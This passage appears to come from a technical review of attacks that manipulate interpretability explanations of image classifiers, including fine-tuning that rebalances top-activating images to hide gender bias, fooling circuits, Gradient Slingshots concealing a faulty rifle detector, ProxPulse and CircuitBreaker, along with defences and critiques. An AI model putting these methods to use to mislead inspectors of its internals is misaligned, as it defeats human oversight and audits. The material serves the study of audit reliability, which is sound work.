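To measure the result, Nanfack and colleagues used the *balance* of a unit's top images, which is the number from the minority group divided by the number from the majority group. Ten photographs of women and twenty of men give a balance of 0.5. They also measured the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, which covers the whole ranking:

$$D_j = \max_t \left| F_{0,j}(t) - F_{1,j}(t) \right|$$

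$F_{0,j}(t)$ and $F_{1,j}(t)$ are the shares of each group's photographs on which unit $j$ has a value of at most $t$. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

The loss and these two measures can disagree, as some invented cases show. The first row is the unit from the example above.

| Version of the unit | Loss | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Approximate balance of the top 30 |
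|---|---|---|---|
| Means of 0.5 for men and 0 for women | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The same unit with all values divided by 10 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Identical distributions for men and women | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Women: half at 1, half at −1. Men: 96% at 0, 2% at 5, 2% at −5 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

Shrinkage lowers this loss, like the other attack losses, without reordering the images. In the last row, the averages match perfectly, but men still fill the entire list. A fall in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is better evidence that the attack worked, because shrinkage alone can't cause it.

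Identical distributions give a balance of 1 only when the groups are the same size. If 30% of the photographs showed women, a unit with no preference would have an expected balance of about 0.43. A low balance can therefore result from the makeup of the probe set instead of a preference in the unit.

### The photographs and the units

The labelled photographs come from *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a study of the pictures of people in the full ImageNet collection. Crowd workers recorded the perceived gender (male, female or unsure), skin colour and age group of the people in 100 random photographs from each of 139 categories, such as programmer and basketball player. Women were under-represented overall.

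Yang and colleagues decided not to publish the labels for individual photographs, because wrong labels could distress the people pictured. Nanfack and colleagues thank Yang for access to the labels. The experiment therefore used labels that an ordinary inspector could not simply download, as the scenario requires.

The 2023 preprint by Nanfack and colleagues reports 14,865 photographs, although 139 categories of 100 photographs make 13,900. They used 75% for the attack and kept the other 25%, roughly 3,500 to 3,700 photographs, to simulate what the regulator would see. One group contained the photographs that showed a man, and the other contained the rest. The second group presumably includes people whose gender the workers couldn't tell, which matters for categories such as scuba diver, where 16.5% of the photographs had the label "unsure".

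Nanfack and colleagues selected the 200 units whose automatically generated descriptions contained "faces", "skin", "person", "human" or "people". They attacked all 200 together so that a bias removed from one unit would be less likely to move to another. Unlike in the other attacks, they kept $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, because they didn't need to adjust it to preserve accuracy.

### More balanced top images

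After the attack, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances on the held-out photographs fell sharply, especially for the units that had differed most between the two groups. Fewer units had top images with low balance, and more had top images with high balance. The fine-tuning had not used any of these photographs, so the attack had changed the units' responses to new pictures of people, at least those from the same source.

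For unit 800, the balance of the top 30 images almost doubled, though some of the original images stayed in the list. The preprint shows similar improvements in randomly chosen units that started with low balance, such as units 943, 1412, 3051 and 3135. The attack usually worked best when the original bias was severe and the photographs contained few people.

However, the balance can double when only a few images change. Going from 6 women and 24 men to 10 women and 20 men means replacing only four of thirty photographs, but it raises the balance from 0.25 to 0.5. A regulator might well still notice that most of the images show men. Nanfack and colleagues did not ask inspectors to judge the lists, so how often the attack would change someone's verdict is uncertain.

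### How much of the output bias remained

Accuracy rose slightly, from 56.45% to 56.56%. To check whether the outputs were still biased, Nanfack and colleagues used two measures for each class $c$, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the correct one and $z$ the group:

$$\text{DDI} = \left| P(\hat{y}=c \mid z=0) - P(\hat{y}=c \mid z=1) \right|$$

$$\text{DEO} = \left| P(\hat{y}=c \mid z=0,\, y=c) - P(\hat{y}=c \mid z=1,\, y=c) \right|$$

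DDI, the difference of disparate impact, compares how often the network assigns the class to photographs from each group, whether or not they belong to the class. DEO, the difference of equal opportunity, makes the same comparison using only photographs that belong to the class. Only three of AlexNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of people, so each measure has three values, given in percentage points.

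| Class | DDI before and after | Relative change in DDI | DEO before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball player | 3.38, 3.14 | −7% | 76.92, 73.07 |
| Bridegroom | 2.67, 1.90 | −29% | 12.34, 12.34 |
| Scuba diver | 0.28, 0.24 | −14% | 5.26, 5.26 |

Nanfack and colleagues write that the relative difference was at most 1% for DDI and at most 4% for DEO, but those limits hold only for the change in percentage points. In relative terms, the DDI for bridegrooms fell by 29% (0.77 points), and the DEO for baseball players fell by 5%.

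For DDI, the relative change is more informative than the absolute change. Most of the labelled photographs belong to none of the three classes, so the network should rarely predict "bridegroom" for either group. When both rates are low, their difference is small too, even if one is many times the other. A fall from 2.67 to 1.90 points could therefore be a noticeable reduction in bias. It could also come from very few photographs, since 0.77 points is about 12 photographs in a group of 1,500.

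The DEO values depend on even fewer photographs. A quarter of the 100 labelled photographs in a category is about 25, and these are split between the two groups. The figures for baseball players match 20/26 and 19/26, so the whole change may be that the network stopped recognising one of 26 men. In that case, it recognised nobody in the other group either time, and that group could contain only a few photographs.

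The comparison hardly makes sense for bridegrooms, because ImageNet defines a bridegroom as a man. The group without men should contain no correctly labelled bridegrooms, except where the workers couldn't tell or made a mistake. The definition also complicates DDI, because a perfect classifier would predict "bridegroom" more often for photographs of men and so have a DDI above zero without making any unfair errors.

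The results still support the main claim for baseball players, whose DEO remained above 70 points. Although the attack had no term to preserve this difference, the maintain loss was enough because it rewards agreement with the original network's outputs, including the biased ones. But there were too few photographs to rule out a moderate reduction in bias, and every value that changed went down.

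### Where the bias could remain in the network

The final layer of AlexNet computes each class score from 4,096 penultimate units, and the attack evened out the mix of men and women in the top images of only 200 of them, about 5%. The outputs could stay biased because the other 3,896 units may still respond differently to men and women. Nanfack and colleagues do not report the gender balance of those units' top images after the attack. If it was as uneven as before, a regulator who looked beyond the units with human-related descriptions might still find the bias.

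It is also unclear how much the regulator could have learned about the outputs from the original top images. The experiment measured the units' balance and the network's bias separately, and did not test whether the unbalanced units caused the biased classifications. They may have contributed little, in which case the attack removed a warning that was correct only by coincidence. If they contributed a lot, it's harder to explain why the outputs changed so little, unless the final layer adapted or other units compensated.

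All this evidence comes from one network and one division into two groups. Nanfack and colleagues leave attributes with more than two groups to future work. Their loss could compare every pair of groups, but each group would have fewer labelled photographs, which would make the averages less reliable.

### Later work on fairwashing

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of this attack or an extension to other attributes. The follow-up by Nanfack and colleagues covers synthetic visualizations and circuits instead, and its 2024 preprint has no fairwashing experiment. Research on fairwashing has continued with other methods. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, aims to defend against attacks like the one by Slack and colleagues.

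*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) also studies image classifiers, but in its scenario the dishonest company manipulates the data it gives the auditor. The researchers fine-tuned three convolutional networks to predict whether people in celebrity photographs were attractive, with heavy makeup as the sensitive attribute. They then altered the audit sample while keeping it statistically close to the original, either in the pixels or in a network's internal representation of the images. An auditor who compares top-activating images would face a similar risk if the model's creator also supplied the probe set.

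*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 proof that fairwashing is possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. Direct inspection can also fail, because the regulator in Nanfack and colleagues' scenario can read every unit's activations and still see a misleadingly balanced set of images.

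## Whether synthetic images, circuits and automatic labels change too

Besides looking at a unit's top-activating images, an inspector can generate a synthetic feature visualization of the unit, trace which earlier channels drive it, or run a program that labels it. If fine-tuning changed the top-activating images but left one of these other explanations unchanged, the two would conflict, and the inspector might notice the manipulation without having the original network.

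### Synthetic images after the push-down and push-up attacks

Nanfack and colleagues generated synthetic images for several channels before and after their attacks. They used gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the channel's activation fastest. The top-activating images changed drastically, but the synthetic images stayed largely the same. In Conv5 of AlexNet, the most common difference was a gradual variation across the pattern. For one channel, the synthetic image still suggested cats even though most of the top-activating images were now goldfish.

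They tentatively suggest that the attack mainly changed weights in the attacked layer. Conv5 comes after several steps that shrink the feature maps, so each of its weights covers a large area of the picture. Changing those weights would probably affect the broad layout of a synthetic image more than its fine detail, which depends on earlier layers.

An inspector who saw cats in the synthetic image and goldfish in the photographs would have reason to be suspicious. But Nanfack and colleagues warn against concluding that synthetic images are harder to manipulate, because neither attack targeted them. They think a network's weights may allow more manipulations than one would expect.

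A disagreement doesn't prove tampering either, because an ordinary network also processes synthetic images and photographs differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on an unaltered Inception V1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They generated synthetic images for the output units and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. A score of 1 means that a synthetic image is processed as similarly to a photograph of its class as two such photographs are to each other, and a score of 0 means that it is no more similar than a photograph from another class. The score stayed near 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A synthetic image can therefore activate the cat unit even though most layers process it differently from a photograph of a cat.

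### Networks that recognise synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit this difference to change a unit's synthetic image without changing its response to photographs. Their first method is a *fooling circuit*, a group of six connected units that they built into Inception V1. Suppose the creator wants a feather unit to look like a doughnut detector. Let $F$ be the feather unit's value and $D$ the value of an existing doughnut unit. Another unit, $E$, is a classifier that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Its task is easy because a synthetic image starts as noise and differs clearly from a photograph at every stage. The deceptive unit can then output

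$$A = [D - kE]_+ + [F - k(1-E)]_+$$

where $k$ is a large constant and the brackets replace negative values with zero. Suppose $k$ is 100. For a photograph with $F = 9$ and $D = 2$, the first bracket is zero and the output is 9, the feather unit's value. For a synthetic image with $F = 1$ and $D = 6$, the second bracket is zero and the output is 6, the doughnut unit's value. Gradient ascent on $A$ therefore produces a doughnut.

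Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer its own fooling circuit, so that synthesizing an image for one unit produced another unit's image. Top-1 accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7% because the circuits' classifier, which distinguishes synthetic images from natural ones, was wrong 0.5% of the time. They could also make the synthetic images show the *Mona Lisa* by adding a unit whose filter contained a picture of the painting.

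In their other method, they added a *silent unit* to each of the 512 channels of a ResNet-50 layer. Each unit's bias is so negative that the unit stays at zero on every training image. Synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than photographs do, so the silent unit switches on during generation and determines the result. All 512 channels ended up with nearly identical synthetic images, and the network's validation accuracy didn't change at all.

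Both methods should leave the top-activating images almost unchanged, since the units respond to photographs as before. The methods also add parts to the network. Bareeva and colleagues point out in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that an inspector with access to the weights can easily spot such additions, especially in a standard architecture.

### How Gradient Slingshots redirects the search

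Bareeva and colleagues designed an attack, *Gradient Slingshots*, to produce the same effect without adding anything to the network. It fine-tunes the existing weights so that the search for a synthetic image ends at a picture of the creator's choice. The creator must know roughly where the search begins, which is usually possible because programs draw the starting noise from a known distribution. The creator can then change how the unit responds along the route from that noise to the chosen picture. Photographs lie elsewhere in the space of possible inputs, so the unit's response to them can stay nearly the same.

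The search usually adjusts a set of coordinates $q$, such as the strengths of the waves that make up an image, instead of the pixels themselves. Let $q_t$ be the coordinates of the target picture. The attack marks out one region around the likely starting points, another around the target, and a "tunnel" of all the straight lines between them. Within the tunnel, the unit's response should be

$$\phi(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|q_t - q\|^2$$

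This is a smooth hill whose peak is the target. Its gradient is $\gamma(q_t - q)$, which points at the target from everywhere in the tunnel. A step of size $\epsilon$ covers a fraction $\epsilon\gamma$ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.1, about half a per cent of the original distance remains after 50 steps. The proof that the search reaches the target covers only plain gradient ascent. In practice, people also shift, scale or rotate the image at random between steps, so experiments were needed to test whether the attack still works under those conditions.

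The fine-tuning objective combines a manipulation loss and a preservation loss. The manipulation loss penalises the difference between the unit's actual and desired gradients at random points in the tunnel. For transformers, the researchers matched the unit's response instead of its gradient, because training on gradients can be difficult in some architectures. The preservation loss penalises changes to the activations of the unit, and of the rest of its layer, on training images. The maintain loss in the top-image attacks is weaker because it compares only the networks' final outputs. For ImageNet, between 0.1% and 10% of the images were enough to preserve the activations.

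The main test on a large convolutional network used the "wolf spider" output unit of ResNet-50, with a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball as the target. In this attack, $\alpha$ is the weight of the preservation loss, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes the attack stronger, whereas a smaller $\alpha$ in Nanfack and colleagues' objective makes the attack weaker.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | CLIP similarity of the synthetic image to the Dalmatian |
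|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.13% | 0.53 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.90 | 76.07% | 0.53 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.64 | 75.13% | 0.69 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.50 | 71.52% | 0.72 |
| $\alpha$ = 0.10 | 30.19% | 0.59 |

The best compromise lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, roughly three times the drop from the push-down attack on all of Conv5, even though it changed only one unit. The synthetic image showed the Dalmatian's eyes, its spotted coat and the green of the ball, but not their arrangement. A much stronger attack ruined the network and made the resemblance worse. The researchers suggest that an overly drastic change creates other peaks far from the target, where the search gets stuck.

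In smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the synthetic image became a nearly perfect copy of the target. In ViT-L/32, a vision transformer, it resembled the target mainly in composition, with figures like sea lions on rocks against a blue background. A comparison of 16 networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 suggests that larger networks are easier to attack. When Bareeva and colleagues replaced the synthetic image of the "cat" unit with a goldfish, accuracy fell by 51 points in the smallest network and by about 2 points in the largest. The largest network also reproduced the goldfish more closely.

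### Hiding a faulty weapon detector

In the most practical demonstration, Bareeva and colleagues trained a small weapon detector on top of a CLIP vision transformer, with every assault rifle in the training data deliberately labelled as a non-weapon. The detector missed all the rifles but recognised 99.3% of other weapons. They then found a direction in activation space that responds to assault rifles, and used Gradient Slingshots to make its synthetic image resemble a gentoo penguin.

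The similarity between the synthetic image and the penguin photograph rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The direction still perfectly separated pictures of rifles from other pictures, and the system still missed every rifle. Its accuracy on other weapons fell to 98.0%. An inspector who traced the wrong decisions to this direction and then generated a synthetic image would conclude that the system was relying on something to do with penguins.

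The researchers imagine that this inspector finds directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of many directions, only a few of which are active for any one image. They found the rifle direction without one, by comparing the average activations for pictures with and without rifles. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of these attacks on sparse-autoencoder features in a vision model. An autoencoder trained on the altered network should find much the same directions after Gradient Slingshots, because the attack preserves activations on photographs. A push-down attack on a whole layer changes those activations, so it is harder to predict what an autoencoder would find afterward.

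### Checking synthetic images against photographs

As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the unit's top-activating images. In the weapon detector, the nine photographs that activated the direction most showed the same things after the attack as before, and there were no penguins in the top 100. The top 100 before and after had a Jaccard similarity (the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.84, so about 91 of the 100 images stayed. For the wolf spider unit, the similarity was 0.56, so about 72 images stayed, and an image of a Dalmatian had moved into first place.

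The inspector doesn't need the original network for this check. If the synthetic image shows a penguin and the photographs show rifles, at least one of them is misleading. The researchers say the check relies on labelled test data and may work less well on unusual inputs. It also assumes that nobody has manipulated the top-activating images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining synthetic images with dataset images for similar reasons. But they cite Nanfack and colleagues' attacks as a reason that combination may still be unreliable.

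### Changing both kinds of images with ProxPulse

When they introduced their later attack, *ProxPulse*, Nanfack and colleagues noted that each existing attack had changed only one kind of image. ProxPulse changes both. It raises a unit's response to everything very close to a target picture, which is meant to create a region of high activation that gradient ascent can find. For channel $j$ and image $x$, the loss is

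$$\ell_j(x) = \log\left(1 + \frac{C}{a_j(x)}\right)$$

$a_j(x)$ is the activation, as before, and $C$ is a million, about a thousand times the activations of the original synthetic images. An activation of 1,000 gives a loss of 6.9, and an activation of a million gives 0.69. The attack loss uses the highest value of $\ell_j$ in a ball around each target image $x^*$:

$$L_{\text{prox}} = \sum_j \sum_{x^*} \max_{\|x - x^*\| \le \rho} \ell_j(x)$$

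The loss $\ell_j$ falls as the activation rises, so it is highest where the activation in the ball is lowest. Training on this loss therefore raises the lowest activation near the target until activations are high throughout the ball.

Finding the exact minimum in the ball would require a separate search for every channel and target at every training step. Nanfack and colleagues avoid this with a first-order approximation, borrowed from a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation. For a small shift $\epsilon$,

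$$\ell_j(x^* + \epsilon) \approx \ell_j(x^*) + \epsilon^\top \nabla_x \ell_j(x^*)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\epsilon$ points along the gradient and has the maximum allowed length, so

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell_j(x^*)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_j(x^*)\|}$$

The program computes one gradient, uses it to shift the target picture by the radius $\rho$, and evaluates the loss at the shifted picture. The radius was 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is the same distance as changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.02. A search that starts from noise is unlikely to land that close to the target by chance, so the attack presumably works because the channel comes to respond to the target's patterns more generally. Unlike Gradient Slingshots, the attack has no loss term that connects the starting noise to the target.

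As with the push-down attack, rescaling a channel's weights can lower the loss without changing the order of the images, so the images are better evidence than the loss.

In AlexNet, ProxPulse aimed at two target photographs in every channel of a layer. Nanfack and colleagues found that the top-activating images changed completely in the channels they displayed, and nearly all the synthetic images turned into variations of one pattern. With a single target, some synthetic images had not changed much. Their 2026 paper reports that accuracy fell by less than 1% across the networks tested, and the 2024 preprint gives these values:

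| Network and attacked layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Conv5 | 56.5% | 56.0% |
| AlexNet, Conv4 | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50, an early layer | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| DenseNet-201, a layer in the third block | 76.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152, a late layer | 82.28% | 82.27% |

For AlexNet's Conv5, the small loss of accuracy affected most classes instead of a few. After ProxPulse, the average CLIP similarity between the synthetic images of different Conv5 channels was 0.983, compared with 0.872 after the push-down attack. The inspector could no longer use either kind of image to distinguish the channels. But a layer in which nearly every channel seems to detect the same thing would look very strange, so the inspector could more easily notice the tampering than work out what the channels do.

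Bareeva and colleagues got much worse results with ProxPulse on the wolf spider unit. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 58.5% with Nanfack and colleagues' setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, and to 69.0% with a far smaller $\alpha$. The synthetic image did not become noticeably more similar to the Dalmatian in either case. The original results concerned hidden layers, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The wolf spider unit is an output, so raising its response to a Dalmatian also raises the score for the wrong class. The maintain loss opposes that change, whereas later layers can compensate for changes in a hidden channel.

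### Why circuits resisted ProxPulse

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's connections that reproduces the response of one unit, called the circuit's head. An inspector who finds a circuit can see how the network computes the head's response, as well as which images excite it. For example, the head might combine an earlier channel that detects curves with another that detects vertical lines.

Nanfack and colleagues found circuits by pruning, which means removing the connections that matter least, following a method that Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez described in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022). The method scores each kernel, the small grid of weights that links one channel to a channel in the next layer. For head $j$, the *attribution score* of kernel $k$ is

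$$\text{Attr}(k) = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{w \in k} \left| w\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial w} \right|$$

where $n_k$ is the number of weights in the kernel and $f_j$ is the head's response. The product inside the bars estimates how much the response would change if one set the weight to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 4 would therefore contribute about 2. The program keeps the highest-scoring kernels, up to a chosen share of the parameters.

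After ProxPulse changed the synthetic image of channel 37 in Conv5, at least half of the main channels in each earlier layer of its circuit remained, and most of them looked much as before. For ten randomly chosen heads in Conv5 and ten in Conv4, the attribution scores also stayed in nearly the same order as in the original network.

When Nanfack and colleagues pruned away all but 30% of the parameters, channel 37's new synthetic image reverted to one similar to the original. They conclude that ProxPulse modifies the network only slightly. The image probably reverted because the pruning scores measure how much each kernel matters for ordinary training images. Kernels that mainly contribute to the response to the two target pictures would score low, so pruning would remove them first.

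But a minor modification can't be the whole explanation in Conv4, where ProxPulse reversed the order of about 64% of the image pairs in the average channel's ranking. The attribution score ignores the sign of each weight's effect. If a kernel that used to raise the channel's response now lowers it by the same amount, its score doesn't change, so a channel could rank photographs very differently and still appear to have the same circuit.

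### Changing the circuit with CircuitBreaker

Nanfack and colleagues then designed *CircuitBreaker* to change the circuit while leaving the head's own appearance and behaviour intact. It applies the ProxPulse loss to the head's original synthetic image, so that this image stays roughly the same. A second term takes pairs of kernels from the same earlier layer, one of which, $t$, had a top score in the original circuit, and adds

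$$\left[\text{Attr}(t) - \text{Attr}(m)\right]_+$$

for each other kernel $m$. This works like the push-up loss, except that it ranks weights instead of images. Fine-tuning lowers the term by making the originally important kernels less important than the others. The usual maintain loss preserves the network's outputs.

The researchers attacked ten heads in each of Conv3, Conv4 and Conv5 of AlexNet, one at a time. Afterward, the order of the attribution scores in the earlier layers correlated only weakly with the original order, while accuracy stayed practically the same. The altered circuits also reproduced their heads' responses as well as the original circuits did, at least when more than half of the parameters were kept.

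One of the heads was channel 2 of Conv5, whose top images included mosques and a teapot. In its original circuit, some earlier channels seemed to detect round outlines and one seemed to detect a vertical axis. After CircuitBreaker, most of the main channels were different, but Nanfack and colleagues found both versions plausible, so someone who saw only the altered circuit would have no obvious reason to doubt it. They also report that their similarity ratio for the channels' synthetic images was mostly below one. The ratio as they define it can't fall below one, so they probably computed its inverse, for which a value below one does indicate a change.

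Attacking many circuits at once was harder. With 30 heads in Conv4, accuracy fell by 0.7 points to 55.8%, and the rank correlation of the attribution scores was about 0.6. One of the two circuits shown had barely changed. The 2026 paper also reports, as its main result, a drop from a nearly perfect correlation to about 0.6. If this figure is Kendall-τ, as in the preprint, about 20% of the kernel pairs swapped order. Most of the ranking stayed the same, but an inspector usually looks at only the few highest-scoring channels, which are the ones the attack tries to replace.

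Circuits can be unstable even when nobody has tampered with the network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that they depend strongly on the images used to find them and often fail to transfer to unfamiliar data. It repeats the search on random subsets of the data to provide stability guarantees. These guarantees protect against an unlucky choice of images, but a circuit that CircuitBreaker has planted in the weights could also be stable across subsets.

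### What automatic labels inherit

Labeling programs can process thousands of units, far more than a person could inspect. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, showed that two of the best-known programs follow the same basic procedure. They run a probe set of images through the network, mark where in the images a unit responds most strongly, and choose the label that best fits the marked regions.

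Network Dissection marks the positions where a unit's values are in the top 0.5% over the whole probe set. It compares them with outlines that people or another network drew around objects, materials, colours and other concepts. The score for a concept is the area where the two overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit's marked region has 100 pixels, the outlined buses have 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score for "bus" is 50/200, or 0.25. The unit gets the label with the highest score.

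MILAN writes a free description from the top-activating images and the marked regions within them. For a set of images $E$, it looks for the description $c$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(c \mid E) - \log p(c)$$

The first term measures how well the description fits these images. The second favours specific descriptions over vague ones by lowering the score of descriptions that people would use for many units. CLIP-Dissect, a third program, compares a unit's activations across the probe set with CLIP's estimates of how well different words match the same images.

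A push-down or push-up attack affects MILAN most directly, because changing the top-activating images changes its input. Network Dissection uses more of the ranking. With 50,000 probe images, its marked positions must come from at least 250 images, so removing ten from the top would hardly matter. But the push-down attack on Conv5 swapped the order of almost a quarter of all image pairs, which could easily change these labels too. The main results of the top-image attacks don't compare labels before and after, so it is unclear how often the labels would change. Gradient Slingshots and silent units should have little effect on any of the three programs, since both leave the response to photographs nearly unchanged.

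Srivastava and colleagues attacked the labels by altering the probe images instead of the weights. In their scenario, the inspector can't collect suitable images for every task and accepts some from the developer, who has changed them too slightly for anyone to see. For each image, the attack searches for a small change that lowers the unit's average response in areas showing the original concept and raises it in areas showing a target concept. The attacker doesn't need to know how the labelling program scores the match between a unit and a concept.

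In a VGG16 network trained to recognise scenes, altering the probe images changed one unit's label from buses to beds in both Network Dissection and MILAN. Altering fewer than 10% of the probe images was enough to manipulate the labels of more than 80% of units. Random noise alone, with a standard deviation of 0.02, changed the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers. Some of those units may have had two almost equally good labels, so a tiny disturbance could switch the label without much change in the unit's apparent meaning.

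An inspector can defeat this attack by collecting their own probe images, because the attack leaves the network unchanged. New images would be less effective against a push-up attack, because that attack also moved goldfish to the top of the ranking for validation images.

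## Whether a changed list is a false explanation, and what an inspector can check

If someone can change a unit's top-activating images while the network's outputs stay nearly the same, Nanfack and colleagues argue, inspectors should be cautious about interpreting a network from such images. In their follow-up on circuits, Nanfack and colleagues name the assumption behind this kind of test. It is *universality*, the idea that networks with the same architecture and similar performance should have similar interpretations. Written out in full, the argument is:

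1. The original network and the altered one behave alike.
2. The top-activating images of the same unit suggest different meanings in the two networks.
3. A method that gives different explanations for networks that behave alike is unreliable.
4. So top-activating images are an unreliable way to explain a unit.

If "behave" refers to the networks' outputs, the accuracy figures and the maintain loss suggest that the two networks behave much alike. The other two premises are easier to dispute.

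### Equal outputs and unequal units

Whether networks that behave alike should get the same explanation depends on what the method explains. A heatmap explains a prediction. Heo and colleagues' original and altered networks relied on much the same pixels, so a heatmap that changed completely had to be wrong for one of them. A list of top-activating images explains a single unit, and networks with different units can produce the same outputs. In the two-unit example, a rotation gave one unit a different top image without changing any output. A method that described that unit the same way before and after the rotation would be wrong at least once, so the universality assumption is false in general for explanations of units.

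Geirhos and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behavior on the relevant test data. Their fooling circuit meets this definition because the feather unit responds to photographs as before, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. An attack on a top-k list cannot meet it if the probe set counts as the relevant data, because the list depends only on the unit's activations on those images and cannot change unless they do.

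Lists of photographs have an advantage over synthetic images because they always correctly show which images in the probe set activate the unit most. The advantage is limited because inspectors usually want to know more than that.

### How much the units themselves changed

The push-down attack on Conv5 left an average Kendall-τ of 0.530, so about 23.5% of image pairs swapped order, compared with 1.6% after fine-tuning without an attack. A random shuffle would swap 50%, so the attack moved the average channel nearly halfway from the baseline to a random order. This suggests that the channels themselves changed, and that their new lists accurately show what now activates them most.

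Nanfack and colleagues interpret similar numbers differently. In the push-up attack, they take τ values above 0.5 as a sign that much of a channel's behaviour survived, although its top images no longer show that behaviour. One way to judge how much survived is to convert τ into a share of variance. If the old and new activations were jointly normal, their correlation would be $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$, and its square would be the share of variance in the new activations that the old ones account for.

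| Case | τ | Swapped pairs | Shared variance, if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv5, fine-tuning without an attack | 0.969 | 1.6% | 99.8% |
| Push-up, channel 43 | 0.740 | 13% | 84% |
| Push-up, Conv5 average | 0.654 | 17% | 73% |
| Push-down, Conv5 average | 0.530 | 23.5% | 55% |
| Push-down, channel 9 | 0.072 | 46% | 1% |

By this estimate, the researchers' reading is reasonable for channel 43, whose top six images became five goldfish and a wig, but generous for the average channel after the push-down attack. It doesn't fit channel 9 at all, and Nanfack and colleagues agree that its activations were fully reordered.

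Real activations are not normally distributed, so these shares are rough. Rank correlations may also be unreliable for this purpose. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways to score how well a text description fits a unit. It used units whose function was already known, such as the output units of a classifier, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, the Pearson correlation did best, with 0.88, and Spearman's rank correlation, a close relative of τ, did worst, with 0.09. The researchers explain that most images neither activate a given unit nor show the concept, and that these images largely determine the score.

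Comparing two versions of a unit is a different task from comparing a unit with a description, but τ has the same weakness, so some of the 23.5% may come from changes in the order of images that barely activate the channel. A Pearson correlation between the old and new activations would give more weight to strong responses, but the main results don't include one.

In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva and colleagues raise the related objection that ProxPulse preserves performance on the main task without explicitly preserving the network's internal representations. It may therefore change how the network works, not just the explanation. The push-down and push-up attacks use the same kind of maintain loss, so the objection applies to them too.

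Gradient Slingshots avoids the problem because its preservation loss covers the activations themselves. An attack on top-activating images can't use such a loss on the whole probe set, because keeping every activation fixed would also keep the list fixed.

A more selective attack would preserve the activations on all images except the few that have to enter or leave the list. For example, it might make a channel that responds to domes respond even more strongly to goldfish. Goldfish are about 0.1% of ImageNet. If they had been scattered evenly through the ranking, moving them all to the top would swap about 0.1% of the pairs and leave Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings at 0.998. The inspector would see ten goldfish and learn nothing about how the channel responds to the other 99.9% of the images. This result would support Nanfack and colleagues' interpretation much better than their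 own results do, because the channel would hardly have changed. Their attack losses contain no term to preserve the remaining activations, so the published experiments don't show whether fine-tuning can achieve this in a whole layer.

### Whether inspectors would draw a different conclusion

The evidence that the new images suggest different meanings comes from Nanfack and colleagues' own inspection and from CLIP-δ. Neither measures what an independent inspector would conclude, and the researchers report no study with human participants.

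A study could reuse Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people predict which of two new photographs activates a unit more. One group would see the original channel's images and predict its responses, and another group would do the same for the altered channel. If both groups did equally well, the new images would explain the altered channel as well as the old ones explained the original. If the second group did much worse, the attack would have made the images less informative. Asking both groups to describe their channel in words would also show whether their conclusions differed.

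The push-up attack suggests one way an accurate list could become less useful. If the attack succeeded completely, every list would accurately show the images that activate its channel most, but all the lists would show goldfish, so an inspector could no longer use them to tell the channels apart.

### How little a maximum reveals about a function

Even without an attack, a unit's highest activations may be of little help in predicting its other activations. Geirhos and colleagues prove a version of this claim. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image, with $d$ values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that a visualization gives the user the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations. The user then applies some rule, which the paper calls a decoder, to predict the activation on every other input. The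 error is the user's largest mistake on any input.

The user can always predict the midpoint between the two extremes and never be wrong by more than half the range:

$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

This prediction uses no information from the two images. The main theorem shows that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every decoder and every function in a given class, there is another function in that class with the same extremes for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range. The theorem covers unrestricted functions, neural networks, neural networks trained to minimise their error on a dataset, functions made of flat pieces, and functions that always increase or always decrease.

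For example, the functions $x^{10}$ and $1-(1-x)^{10}$ of one input both increase from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, so they have the same extremes. At $x=0.5$, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Someone who knows only the extremes can't do better than guess 0.5 for the value there, which is wrong by almost half the range for either function.

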